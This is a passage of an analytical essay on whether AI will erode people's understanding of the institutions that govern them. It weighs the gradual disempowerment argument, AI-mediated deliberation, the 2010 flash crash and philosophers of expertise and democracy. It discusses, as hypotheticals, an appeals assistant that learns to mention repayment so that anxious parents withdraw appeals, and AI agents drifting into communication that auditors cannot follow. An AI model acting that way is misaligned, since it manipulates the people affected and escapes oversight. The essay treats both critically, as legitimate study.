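So people can sometimes learn from a model that its builders don't understand, but the conditions here were unusually good. The researchers had full access to AlphaZero's internals, chess has fixed rules and an endless supply of positions, and the pupils were among the best players alive. The pupils learned from examples, and the researchers found the concepts difficult to name without oversimplifying them. An appeal judge who had developed an intuition for the risk score would still have to give reasons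 in words. A similar method might help a benefits agency's analysts or an outside auditor with access to the model and thousands of files, but Ines has only one file and a deadline.

### Agreement and understanding in the Habermas Machine

When understanding is spread over many people, it depends on how well they can learn from one another, and AI might help with that too. The best-known experiment is by Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They trained a language model to mediate discussions and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher whose theory of communication inspired it. Small groups in the United Kingdom discussed divisive subjects such as Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and universal childcare. The model used each person's written opinion to draft a statement that the whole group might accept, then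 revised the draft after participants criticised it.

Tessler and colleagues report that their 5,734 participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at 56 per cent of cases according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The model's statements presented the majority's position better than the mediators' did, but were no better at including the minority's. Groups disagreed less after discussions mediated by the model, but not after unmediated ones. The researchers found the same in a citizens' assembly selected to reflect the country's population.

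The experiment doesn't show whether anyone came to understand childcare policy better. Tessler and colleagues designed the model to maximise the group's approval of its statements. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, an account of a 2025 talk by members of the team, lists the study's questions, which include whether AI mediation helps groups find common ground and whether it reduces division. Participants may well have learned what their neighbours thought, which has some value. But a group can agree that childcare should be affordable and fairly funded even if none of its members could explain how a subsidy affects nursery fees. A statement may even win approval more easily if it leaves out how a policy works, since people often disagree about that.

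In an earlier randomised trial, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, although neither changed their policy positions. These results don't show whether participants understood the policy any better. Researchers could measure that quite easily by asking participants to explain how the policy works before and after the discussion, much as Fernbach and colleagues did in their experiments on political extremism.

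The Habermas Machine is now dated, because language models have changed a great deal since 2024. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, still found relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepted the statistics but argued that AI should strengthen the human relationships in a debate. Forethought builds on the Habermas Machine experiment in a proposal for "fast facilitation", in which an AI system privately interviews between 3 and 300 people and maps the considerations on each side before it suggests anything. Such a map would show people the reasons for their disagreement, so it could teach them more than a consensus statement does. Forethought is unsure whether current models can draw accurate maps during a debate.

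### Institutions that prefer to be hard to read

This argument assumes that the records exist and that somebody will hand them over. Araujo, who works inside a government, doubts that technology is the main obstacle. He writes that Brazilian politicians are used to choosing what they disclose and that officials want to minimise risk. He concludes that the real barriers lie partly in institutions that benefit from complexity. An agency may face fewer appeals if its rules confuse people, and an insurer may pay fewer claims if nobody can follow its exclusions.

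Better tools could make such institutions more secretive. Forethought concedes that AI analysis of public material would be most valuable where organisations hide the most, and that it would give them another reason to disclose selectively. Institutions can already evade freedom-of-information requests. Under structured transparency, a hostile agency could doctor its records before depositing them, perhaps using its own AI. Forethought also expects governments and companies to be the main early users of its tools for strategic awareness, because good analysis may need a lot of expensive computing. If so, the gap between Ines and the agency might widen before it narrows.

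Sometimes an agency can't disclose its methods even if it wants to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues that the law makes government AI opaque as much as technical complexity does, because it gives private suppliers a central role and shields them from scrutiny. If a company owns the formula behind the risk score and won't disclose it, a chatbot can't explain it to Ines.

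Forethought replies that the tools would probably still do more good than harm because public material alone leaves so much room for improvement, though it isn't confident of this. A tracker could compare an agency's claims with its published statistics and budgets without the agency's permission. Claimants could also pool their letters. If three thousand parents did this, AI could look for what the suspended families had in common and might find the double change of nursery without seeing the formula. The result would be rough, since parents who lost money would be more likely to take part, and the agency could change the score the following month. But it would give Ines a prediction she could act on.

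Forethought would begin with oversight bodies that already have a legal right to see withheld records. In the United States, an inspector general, an official who investigates a government agency from within, could use AI to check whether the agency had good grounds for withholding each document. The documents would never leave the inspector's systems. Developers could also test their tools on internal records from old scandals that are now public, such as the emails of the energy company Enron. Good results might persuade legislators to give oversight bodies continuous access to records.

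This order is sensible, and the plan addresses one legitimate reason for secrecy. Publishing a fraud score in full would help fraudsters, but an inspector could test the score without publishing it. However, the plan leaves the hardest cases until last. Continuous access would probably need new laws, and Forethought expects that the institutions concerned may resist them. People could use AI to understand published rules without anyone's cooperation, and officials who wanted to help could also use it to find provisions worth deleting. Ines could therefore have a good guide to the childcare regulations long before anyone outside the agency can examine the score that stopped her money.

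## The argument that AI will run institutions few people can follow

Forethought's plans for inspectors and secure record stores assume that people still run the agency and that other people make the final decisions when checking it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI slowly took over both jobs.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work, pay taxes and staff the police. The second reason is easy to overlook, since no state has ever been able to do without its population. As AI replaces people, governments and companies lose much of their reason to look after them. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying anyone.

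This argument is mainly about influence, but it also concerns understanding. If AI replaces the officials and managers who make decisions, fewer people will see how those decisions are made. Kulveit and colleagues also think laws may become harder to read.

### Why institutions would hand over their decisions

A company whose managers approve every investment and supplier will be slower than a rival that leaves these decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI's decisions to eventually be better as well as faster, so the cautious company may lose business until it drops its checks or closes. Even if all its managers want to understand what the company is doing, competition could force them to stop trying.

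States compete too, above all in defence. Using AI would also save them money on staff, and some rulers would welcome administrators that don't take bribes, build up a following or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

Competition gives banks, trading firms and armies a much stronger reason to delegate to AI than it gives an agency like the one that stopped Ines's childcare benefit. No rival agency will take its claimants if it is slow, so the pressure to delegate would come mostly from the budget. The legislature can require a caseworker to read every file if it is willing to pay for one, just as governments already pay for judges, who are slow and expensive.

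The agency would also face what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. People stop preparing for a job once they expect AI to take it over. A student who thinks software will soon handle benefit claims has little reason to spend years learning benefit law, and the agency has little reason to teach her. Experienced caseworkers could then retire without successors before any software can replace them. If the software later turned out worse than expected, the agency would have no trained staff to handle claims instead.

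### A milder scenario and an extreme one

In the milder scenario, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, public services work well, and crime and petty corruption fall. Elections continue and politicians still pass laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. Citizens find it harder to understand or criticise what the government does. Oversight boards still exist, but the reasoning behind a decision may be too complex for their members to review without using more AI.

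Suppose Ines appeals, and the judge asks a second AI model whether her risk score was sound. The judge then depends on the second model much as the agency depends on the first. The second model could still be a useful check if a different company built it, trained it on different data and gained nothing by approving the score. If the agency's own supplier provides both models, the arrangement is close to what *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls self-referential opacity, in which the party being governed also designs, runs and interprets the process that governs it.

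In the extreme scenario of absolute disempowerment, states pursue their own survival and treat people as an inconvenience, and markets move too fast for people to take part. AI systems write and interpret most of the law, and they might favour "machine-compatibility over human understanding", in which case nobody could follow the rules without help from AI.

A childcare law of this kind might consist of several million numbers instead of sentences about working hours and nurseries, with software applying them to each family in the same way every time. Ines could still ask an AI assistant what to do, as people now ask a lawyer. But a lawyer has read the statute and could teach her what it means, whereas nobody could teach her this one, so she would have lost understanding in principle of the law itself.

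Both scenarios are conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about what might happen and have no measurements of how far it has gone. Their evidence is largely historical. For example, states funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and so have less reason to listen to them. This supports the claim that governments are more responsive when they depend on their citizens, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will make laws unreadable. The milder scenario is easier to believe because officials would only have to rely more on tools they find helpful. In the extreme one, Kulveit and colleagues don't explain why legislators and judges would accept laws they could not read.

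Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to watch for the problem and slow it. Researchers could track the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of how well people can follow it. In fields such as law and science, governments could require AI systems, or what they produce, to meet a high standard for how well people can understand them. But Kulveit and colleagues concede that limiting AI often means giving up something valuable, which gives companies and countries a reason to evade the limits.

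*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates how quickly people could lose the capacity to govern. In the simulation, that capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These numbers depend on assumptions that Sahoo chose, so they are not forecasts. The paper's more useful contribution is its proposal that the law reserve some important decisions for human deliberation, even where AI would decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate when they stop doing it.

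### Horvitz and West's narrowing window

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, focus more on the technology than on the state. Their editorial *A narrowing window to understand AI* appeared in Science in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they want people to keep enough insight into AI systems for meaningful oversight, which they don't think requires understanding every parameter. They think people can catch some risks early even with partial understanding.

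They describe *operational opacity*, which arises when AI systems design and refine other AI systems. People can see the results but find it harder and harder to explain what produces them. Suppose Ines's agency lets an AI system rebuild the risk score every month. Overpayments fall, so the managers are satisfied, but no analyst chose the new inputs or knows why the system dropped the old ones.

The agency would also have trouble explaining changes between versions. *Update Opacity* (2026) discusses cases in which experts cannot say why a new version of a model gives a different answer to the same input. Ines's file might pass in March and fail in April even though nothing in her life has changed. The technical documents may contain an explanation, but it won't help a caseworker who can't find it before the decision is due. Horvitz and West suggest that AI systems that help develop AI should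 also produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine.

*Interactional opacity* arises between AI systems that communicate with each other. Their exchanges may drift away from human language and reasoning while the systems can still interpret them. For example, the agency's AI agent might settle thousands of queries a day with the agents of nurseries and banks, and over time these agents might replace full sentences with short codes. An auditor could read every message in the log and still not know why the agency stopped a payment. Horvitz and West want researchers to study such networks and encourage forms of communication that people can follow.

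The editorial's third concern is a growing asymmetry between what AI systems learn about people and what people know about AI. An agent that works with someone for years can build a detailed model of her preferences and what lies behind them, including fear, uncertainty and the need to belong. Suppose the agency's appeals assistant learns from many conversations that anxious parents withdraw their appeals when a message mentions repayment. If the agency rewards it for closing cases quickly, it may begin to mention repayment more often, even though no official asked it to. Ines would see only a polite message. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026), a commentary on the editorial, calls this asymmetry a form of power, even though the system has no will of its own.

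Horvitz and West also warn that people may "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", a problem that better explanations can't solve. Hila has a similar worry about reliable chatbots.

The editorial is a warning, not a study, and some of its claims are better established than others. Horvitz and West say that AI systems already refine other AI systems, but they present the drift in communication between agents as a possibility. Developers may be able to prevent that drift fairly easily by requiring agents to write to each other in ordinary language, although the messages could still be misleading.

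### One-sided visibility

Concern about institutions that know a lot about people but hide their own workings predates chatbots. A "black box" can be a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, or a device whose workings nobody outside can see. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued that search engines, credit bureaus and financial firms had become both, because they recorded people's lives in detail and kept their own methods secret.

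*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* attributes the obstacle in his cases to concealment by the operators rather than to complexity. A legislature can force companies to disclose methods they conceal, but it can't deal with operational opacity in the same way, because the operator may have no explanation to disclose.

The philosopher John Danaher gave the wider worry its name in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Algocracy is government by algorithm. He set aside privacy and asked whether public decisions remain legitimate when people cannot follow the reasons for them. His argument runs roughly like this:

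1. A legitimate public decision procedure must let the people it affects take part in it and understand it.
2. Governments increasingly rely on algorithms whose reasoning people cannot follow.
3. That reliance limits people's participation and understanding.
4. So it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even when the decisions are good.

The first step is the contestable one, because anyone who judges governments only by their results will reject it. Such a person will see no threat in an automated benefits agency that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced. Danaher accepts that algorithms may make better decisions, which is why he calls the problem a threat and not simply an error. He considers resisting such systems and adapting people to them, and thinks neither is likely to work without giving up other things people value.

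In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) explains more fully what could be wrong with power that does good. His term "automatic authorities" refers to automated systems through which people exercise power by shaping what others may know and have, and what their options are. He thinks such power must serve a justified purpose, follow proper procedures, and be in the hands of people with the authority to use it. Proper procedures include giving people the opportunity and ability to understand the reasons for a decision, and a way to contest it.

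Automation can extend power even when the rule is simple. Lazar notes that software can disable a leased car as soon as the driver misses a payment, whereas lenders used to depend on an unreliable debt collection process. Automation also concentrates power. The head of the company behind COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, could influence bail decisions in many American jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Previously, no individual could have done that without going through legislatures or courts.

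Lazar's standards help separate problems that the phrase "black box" lumps together. If Ines's agency published the formula for her score, the score would be much less opaque. But a private supplier might still decide how much a change of nursery should count.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, automated systems in US financial markets moved too fast for people to follow. Share prices were already falling that day amid worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

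The company used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. According to the regulators, the crash then developed like this:

1. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them again.
2. They found few other buyers, so they traded heavily with each other. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
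3. These trades raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. Prices fell so sharply that many firms' systems stopped trading, which left even fewer buyers.

At 2:45 the exchange's software halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, their price steadied and began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares, a few of which sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By about 3:00 most prices had returned to sensible levels.

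The regulators published their full account on 30 September, almost five months later. Although they had the trading records and could question the firms, their account did not settle the matter. CME Group, which owned the futures exchange, denied that the fund's selling had caused the crash and pointed out that the selling made up less than 9 per cent of the volume while it lasted.

In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with contributing to the 2010 flash crash. He had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. The regulators' report on the crash had not mentioned him, and Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), thought it very unlikely that his orders had caused it. They thought market conditions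 that day and the way a mutual fund had sold its futures contracts were enough to explain the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading when prices fell.

The collapse lasted minutes but took months to explain, and specialists still disagreed about its causes years later. Each program could have been understandable on its own. The trouble came from how the programs interacted, as it did with the two booksellers' pricing rules. Interactional opacity can therefore arise even when AI agents have no private language. More capable systems that change their own behaviour would probably make an investigation harder, though AI could also help investigators search the records.

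The crash is a less convincing precedent for losing control. The five-second halt worked even though nobody yet knew what was happening. In June, well before their final report, regulators approved automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too sharply. Stopping a market for a few seconds does very little harm, but if the agency stopped all payments for five months while it investigated its risk score, Ines and thousands of other parents would be unable to pay their nurseries.

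### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who gives a similar account, for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their scenarios, automation weakens citizens, who can then do less to prevent more automation. Jedlička thinks they neglect the opposite feedback, in which automation makes people angry and their anger slows it down.

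Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included strikes in creative industries, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. AI also threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so Jedlička doubts that they will all move towards the same result.

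He also thinks that people may react to the expectation of very powerful AI before it arrives, strongly enough to change how AI develops. He calls this a "social singularity". It doesn't require people to understand AI accurately, just as customers who wrongly believe that their bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Parents might campaign against a risk score because nobody can explain it to them, whether or not it is fair, even though the lack of explanation also makes the score harder to challenge.

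Kulveit and colleagues could reply that they expect people to resist and have given reasons why resistance may fail. In their summary, they ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising, which may turn both the law and public opinion against voters. Taxing AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs protects those people but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. AI surveillance could also help governments predict protests and shut them down.

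Some of Jedlička's material supports this reply. He admits that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived direct effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks. He also accepts that a gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He uses historical comparisons to show what is possible and doesn't claim that history will repeat itself.

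Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance too briefly to justify confidence that it would fail. A smooth, worldwide decline is one possibility, and probably not the most likely. But he doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and even successful resistance might not make institutions easier to understand. For example, workers might win a rule that keeps caseworkers in their jobs, but those caseworkers might still approve scores they can't explain.

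Other critics doubt that AI is as opaque as these arguments suggest. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, technical complexity is only one of several sources of opacity, and engineers who can't fully explain a model can still describe its data, its error rates and how they tested it. An appeal judge could learn from the error rates that the score is wrong for one family in three, and suspend its use without knowing how it works.

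States also have long experience with processes that nobody can follow in full. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) points to courts and science, which are slow and expensive but have the authority to settle disputed facts. The United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* notes that AI produces decisions faster than any court could review them, but a court doesn't have to review them all. It can examine one suspension and order the agency to change how it treats every similar family, as long as the agency can find those families and judges can still compel it to act.

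### Does incomprehension cause the loss of control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* mainly argues that people will lose influence because institutions will stop needing them. This could happen even if people understood how those institutions worked. A government funded by taxes from AI companies could publish its budget and explain every decision in plain language, yet still ignore its citizens, who would understand why.

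Lazar gives a real example of this from the COVID-19 pandemic, when some public health authorities wanted phone apps that would feed a central record for tracing contacts. Google and Apple, whose operating systems run most phones, chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support manual tracing in this way. Anyone could understand the choice, but Lazar thinks the health authorities should have made it rather than the two companies.

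Control can also survive without much understanding, as it did when the futures exchange stopped the crash before anyone could explain it.

A legislature can switch off a risk score without knowing how it works, but to keep the score and stop it penalising parents who change nurseries, someone has to discover that it does so. The less people understand a system, the more they have to choose between accepting it whole and abandoning it. Once an agency has let its caseworkers go, abandoning the system may cost so much that the agency has no real choice. In that case, lack of understanding and dependence on the system both contribute to the loss of control.

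Opacity can also hide the loss until late. Citizens of an oil state can see where its money comes from, but they would find it much harder to notice that an appeals assistant had learned to discourage anxious parents from appealing. Each parent sees only her own messages, and the agency sees only that appeals have fallen. People can't resist a change they haven't noticed, so this opacity weakens Jedlička's case more than the visible loss of jobs does.

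Researchers could test part of this argument by comparing agencies that automate to the same degree but differ in how well outsiders can understand their systems. If opacity does harm by itself, the more opaque agencies should take longer to find and correct the same kinds of error, even where claimants have equal rights of appeal. If they don't take longer, reformers would do better to protect the right to appeal, and the staff who hear appeals, than to demand simpler models.

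## The argument that people need not understand

A legislature could protect the right to appeal, and the staff who hear appeals, without expecting Ines to understand anything about her risk score. Some writers think that would be enough. They argue that most people have never understood the systems they live under and never will. Like Weber's streetcar passenger, people can manage perfectly well as long as the system runs and somebody can fix it, so they need only a way to tell whom to rely on.

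### Whitehead and Hayek

In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilisation advances by adding to the "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". He attacked the maxim that people should always think about what they are doing. He was writing about mathematical symbols. Open Horizons' *Whitehead's Introduction to Mathematics* explains that good notation lets people carry out steps of reasoning almost mechanically, by eye, that would otherwise take hard thought. For example, a child can get the right answer by long multiplication without knowing why the method works. *A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"* (2024) treats Whitehead's sentence about civilisation as a forecast of automation.

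Whitehead still wanted people to think. In his next sentence, which appears in an extract on the website Book Excerptise, he compares thinking to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses, and must be saved for decisive moments. Anyone who uses Whitehead to defend relying on AI therefore has to explain how Ines will recognise those moments.

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, quoted Whitehead and applied the idea to markets. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, the price rises. Firms that use tin buy less of it or switch to a substitute, which makes the substitute scarcer, so its users adjust too. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, although perhaps only a handful know why it is scarce. Hayek compares them to an engineer watching a few dials. He claims only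 that they move in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly.

Hayek thinks a central planner would do worse, because people on the spot hold much of the relevant knowledge, such as a shipper who knows which vessels are sailing half empty. The statistics that reach the planner leave this knowledge out, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality.

Prices work this well only when they reflect what buyers and sellers know. When two booksellers' pricing rules pushed a book about flies above a million dollars, the price carried no information about the supply of books. Ines's case also differs because her agency gives her a decision rather than a price, and Hayek's argument partly supports her against the agency. She knows that she changed nurseries because the first one closed, but the score counts only the change. Hayek says that society can use such knowledge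 only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates in it. His argument shows that people can do without understanding the whole system, but it gives no reason to ignore what they know about their own part of it.

### When deferring is rational

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a layperson can rationally believe an expert even if she could not carry out the expert's inquiry or understand its evidence. A patient, for example, can have good reasons to believe that her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, and Hardwig argues that this makes her belief in the diagnosis rational. His view conflicts with a long philosophical tradition that holds that a rational person thinks for herself. But nobody has time to check everything, and people who tried would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

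Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams examined more than two million pictures to find 47 relevant events. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or only the community as a whole knows them.

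Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is protecting colleagues. Other experts need such suspicions less because they can test the argument itself. A layperson can usually check an expert only by asking another expert, which makes her depend on the second expert too. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on each other but rejects Hardwig's claim that laypeople have no evidence for what they believe on an expert's word.

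One of Hardwig's conditions is that a chain of people relying on each other must end with somebody who has the evidence, which is a problem for opaque AI. An appeal judge might rely on Ines's agency, the agency on its analyst, and the analyst on a model whose reasons nobody has worked out. A defender can answer that a long record of correct predictions is evidence too, just as doctors had good grounds for prescribing aspirin before anyone could explain how it worked. This seems right if the question is whether the score predicts overpayments. It doesn't settle whether the agency should stop a family's money because of a prediction, since that is partly a question of values and Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there can be evidence.

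Willard (1990), in *Authority*, describes the resulting dilemma for public decisions. Decision-makers must rely on experts, but deferring to them tends to close off debate, and asking each person to master every complex field is no solution. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, warns that accepting this dependence uncritically may leave a gap between what people know and what they understand. Defenders of the view that people need not understand can accept that Ines would have this gap but deny that it does her much harm.

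### Lippmann and Dewey

Democracies expect citizens to judge the people they rely on. In *The Phantom Public*, the American journalist Walter Lippmann (1925) thought citizens couldn't judge them on the merits of each question. He spent most of his time watching public affairs and still could not keep up with what democratic theory required of him. He expected little from civic education, because problems change faster than teachers can grasp them. He also expected little from more information, because even if radio let everyone hear everything that happened everywhere, people would ignore the Sinking Fund Commission and probably listen to the Prince of Wales.

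Lippmann didn't think insiders were better people than outsiders. They understand a problem because they work on it, and an excellent car manufacturer may talk nonsense about politics. So he left the public a smaller job, which was to judge whether the people in charge were following a settled rule or their own arbitrary wishes. He suggested rough tests that outsiders could apply without understanding the substance:

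- Do many of the people who live under the rule protest against it?
- Do people often break it?
- Which side in a dispute refuses to submit its whole claim to an inquiry and accept the result?
- Does a proposed new rule include a way to settle what it means, a way to amend it by consent, and a duty to give notice of amendments?

Voters could learn a lot about Ines's agency from these tests. If it refused to let an inspector examine the score, they could hold that against it without knowing any statistics. If it replaced the model every month without telling anyone, it would fail the test of notice. But people protest against a rule only if they know about it. Parents who lost money after changing nurseries don't know that they have this in common. Each would complain alone, and Lippmann thought the public should leave individual complaints to tribunals.

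The philosopher John Dewey replied to Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He agreed that no citizen could be competent in everything, and that people often could not trace the distant decisions that affected them. But he thought Lippmann was wrong to give up on the public. People learn through shared language, tools and inquiry, so a public can get better at seeing what affects it even if none of its members becomes cleverer. This would require free research into what institutions do to people, with the results published in full and presented so that ordinary readers could follow them. Experts could do the research, but they would still need to hear from everyone else. In Dewey's example, a shoemaker may know best how to fix a shoe but still needs the wearer to say where it pinches.

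Dewey admitted that the knowledge such a public needed did not yet exist, and he did not predict that it would. Lippmann's joke about the Prince of Wales is a good objection to Dewey, since publishing research doesn't make anyone read it. AI could help by pooling thousands of suspension letters and telling parents that changing nurseries had put their money at risk. Those parents would then be something like the public Dewey hoped for. But AI could also monitor the Sinking Fund Commission for people who have no interest in it. They would be better protected without understanding any more than Lippmann's outsiders did.

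### What transparency can damage

Dewey relied heavily on publicity, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned its effects in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that openness can encourage deception even as it reduces secrecy. Officials who know that the public will read their words may write evasively or hide their real reasons. Large amounts of unsorted information also don't help people decide whom to trust. O'Neill thought that people needed ways to check particular claims, and that professionals should answer to independent people who understand their work.

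In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen develops Onora O'Neill's criticism of transparency. Experts often have reasons that outsiders cannot follow. If they must justify every decision to the public, they can make up reasons the public will accept, which is dishonest, or limit themselves to decisions that are easy to justify, which makes them worse at their jobs. For example, an experienced caseworker may recognise a false alarm from small details in a file. If the agency lets her lift a suspension of benefits only on grounds from a published list, she may have to leave a family without money.

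Nguyen accepts that transparency also exposes corruption and bias, and he expects only uncomfortable compromises between trust and openness. The World Bank review that Araujo cites suggests that these benefits are substantial. O'Neill and Nguyen's criticism applies less directly to software, because a formula gives the same risk score whether or not an auditor reads it. But its designers might drop an accurate factor because it would be awkward to explain, so some of the harm Nguyen describes would remain.

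### A personal AI agent

These arguments suggest a use for AI that involves very little explaining. Ines could give a personal AI agent, software that acts on her behalf, access to her payslips and nursery contracts. It would report changes on time, answer the agency's letters and appeal if her payments stopped. She would judge it as most people judge an accountant, by whether the money arrives and how often something goes wrong. She might never learn that the agency uses a risk score.

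Hardwig's reasons for refusing to defer and Lippmann's tests help show when she could reasonably trust such an agent:

- She can see its track record on cases like hers, including its failures, and the company that sells it did not compile the record.
- People who gain nothing from its success check its work, using methods that don't depend on the same AI model.
- She can take her records to a rival agent without much trouble. This gives the company a reason to serve her well, and gives her a second opinion.
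- She can contest errors. The company must correct and pay for the agent's mistakes, and the agency must still let her reach a person if the agent fails.

Many accountants nearly meet these conditions. Ines's agency doesn't, because she has no rival agency to turn to. So she could have good reason to trust her own agent even if she had none to trust the agency. But even a good agent would struggle to appeal against a score whose workings the agency kept secret.

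### Who checks the agent?

Ines cannot tell whether her agent is reliable on benefit law. She could ask a second agent, but it might run on the same model and make the same mistakes. The company behind her agent might also have a conflict of interest, perhaps because it sells software to the benefits agency or earns a commission from a chain of nurseries.

Defenders can reply that clients have the same problem with accountants, and that a few people can check on behalf of everyone else. A consumer group could invent 500 families, give their details to every agent on the market, and compare the advice with that of experienced welfare lawyers, without examining how the models work internally.

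This is a good reply, but if the lawyers took their own answers from AI, as Hila fears professionals will, the test would only compare AI systems with each other. Most people can do without understanding benefit law only as long as some people still understand it well. Somebody would have to pay to train those experts, even when the agents seemed to make them unnecessary.

Good checks also achieve little unless bad results have consequences. A company that loses customers over bad results has to respond. If gradual disempowerment left institutions with no need for people's work or taxes, they could ignore bad results.

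### Results that take years

Ines can see the payments that arrive, but not an allowance that her agent failed to claim. If the agent advised her to work fewer hours to keep her childcare benefit, she might discover thirty years later that this had reduced her pension. By then the company behind the agent might no longer exist. Lippmann recognised a similar problem in distant government, where consequences can be so remote and delayed that people don't notice errors promptly. This weakens his proposal, since people protest and break rules only after they notice something is wrong.

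Testers could get a verdict on agents' advice sooner by running the agents on old cases whose outcomes they know, although the rules may have changed and a model may have seen the outcomes in its training data. A legislature could also require companies to insure their agents' advice, which would give insurers a reason to examine it now. Ines could make the decisions that are hard to reverse herself, much as Whitehead's general saves his cavalry for decisive moments. But cutting her hours might look like a routine adjustment, so she would also have to rely on the agent to warn her that the moment was decisive.

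### Is self-government valuable in itself?

Even if the agents passed every test and all families received the money they were due, Dewey could still object. In his chapter *Search for the Great Community*, he describes democracy as an idea wider than any state can embody, which must also shape families, schools, industry and religion. According to Levine's *democracy as education, education for democracy*, Dewey defined democracy as any process by which a community learns together. Parents who meet in an agency's waiting room can compare letters, discover that changing nurseries is risky and campaign for a better rule. If their agents quietly settled each suspension, the parents might never meet or learn that they shared a problem.

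Lippmann would reply that citizens don't direct public affairs now, so they would lose only the pretence of doing so. He thought much of the disenchantment with democracy came from the impossible ideal of a citizen who understands everything. Defenders can add that delegation saves time. Instead of filling in forms, Ines could spend those hours on a parents' council, where she would have more influence. She might equally spend them resting, which would also be fine.

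These replies work well for paperwork, since filling in forms was never an important part of self-government. They are less convincing when people have to decide what the rules should be. Ines can't tell from an agent's record of successful appeals whether it would vote well on her behalf, because no later result can show who ought to get help with childcare. She could let the agent handle her claim and keep the vote for herself, but to vote well she would need to know roughly how the benefit works and what a change in the rules would do.

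## Has understanding fallen as institutions have grown?

About a century ago, Weber and Lippmann both believed that people understood very little of the systems they lived under, but neither measured it. The argument that AI will reduce people's understanding builds on their view and assumes that governing systems have become more complex while people's understanding hasn't kept up. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but they have measured the law far more thoroughly than people's knowledge of it.

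### How much the law has grown

*Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) compared the federal statutes of the United States and Germany in each year from 1994 to 2018. It counted words, structural elements (chapters, sections and smaller units) and cross-references from one section to another.

| | US, 1994 | US, 2018 | Change | Germany, 1994 | Germany, 2018 | Change |
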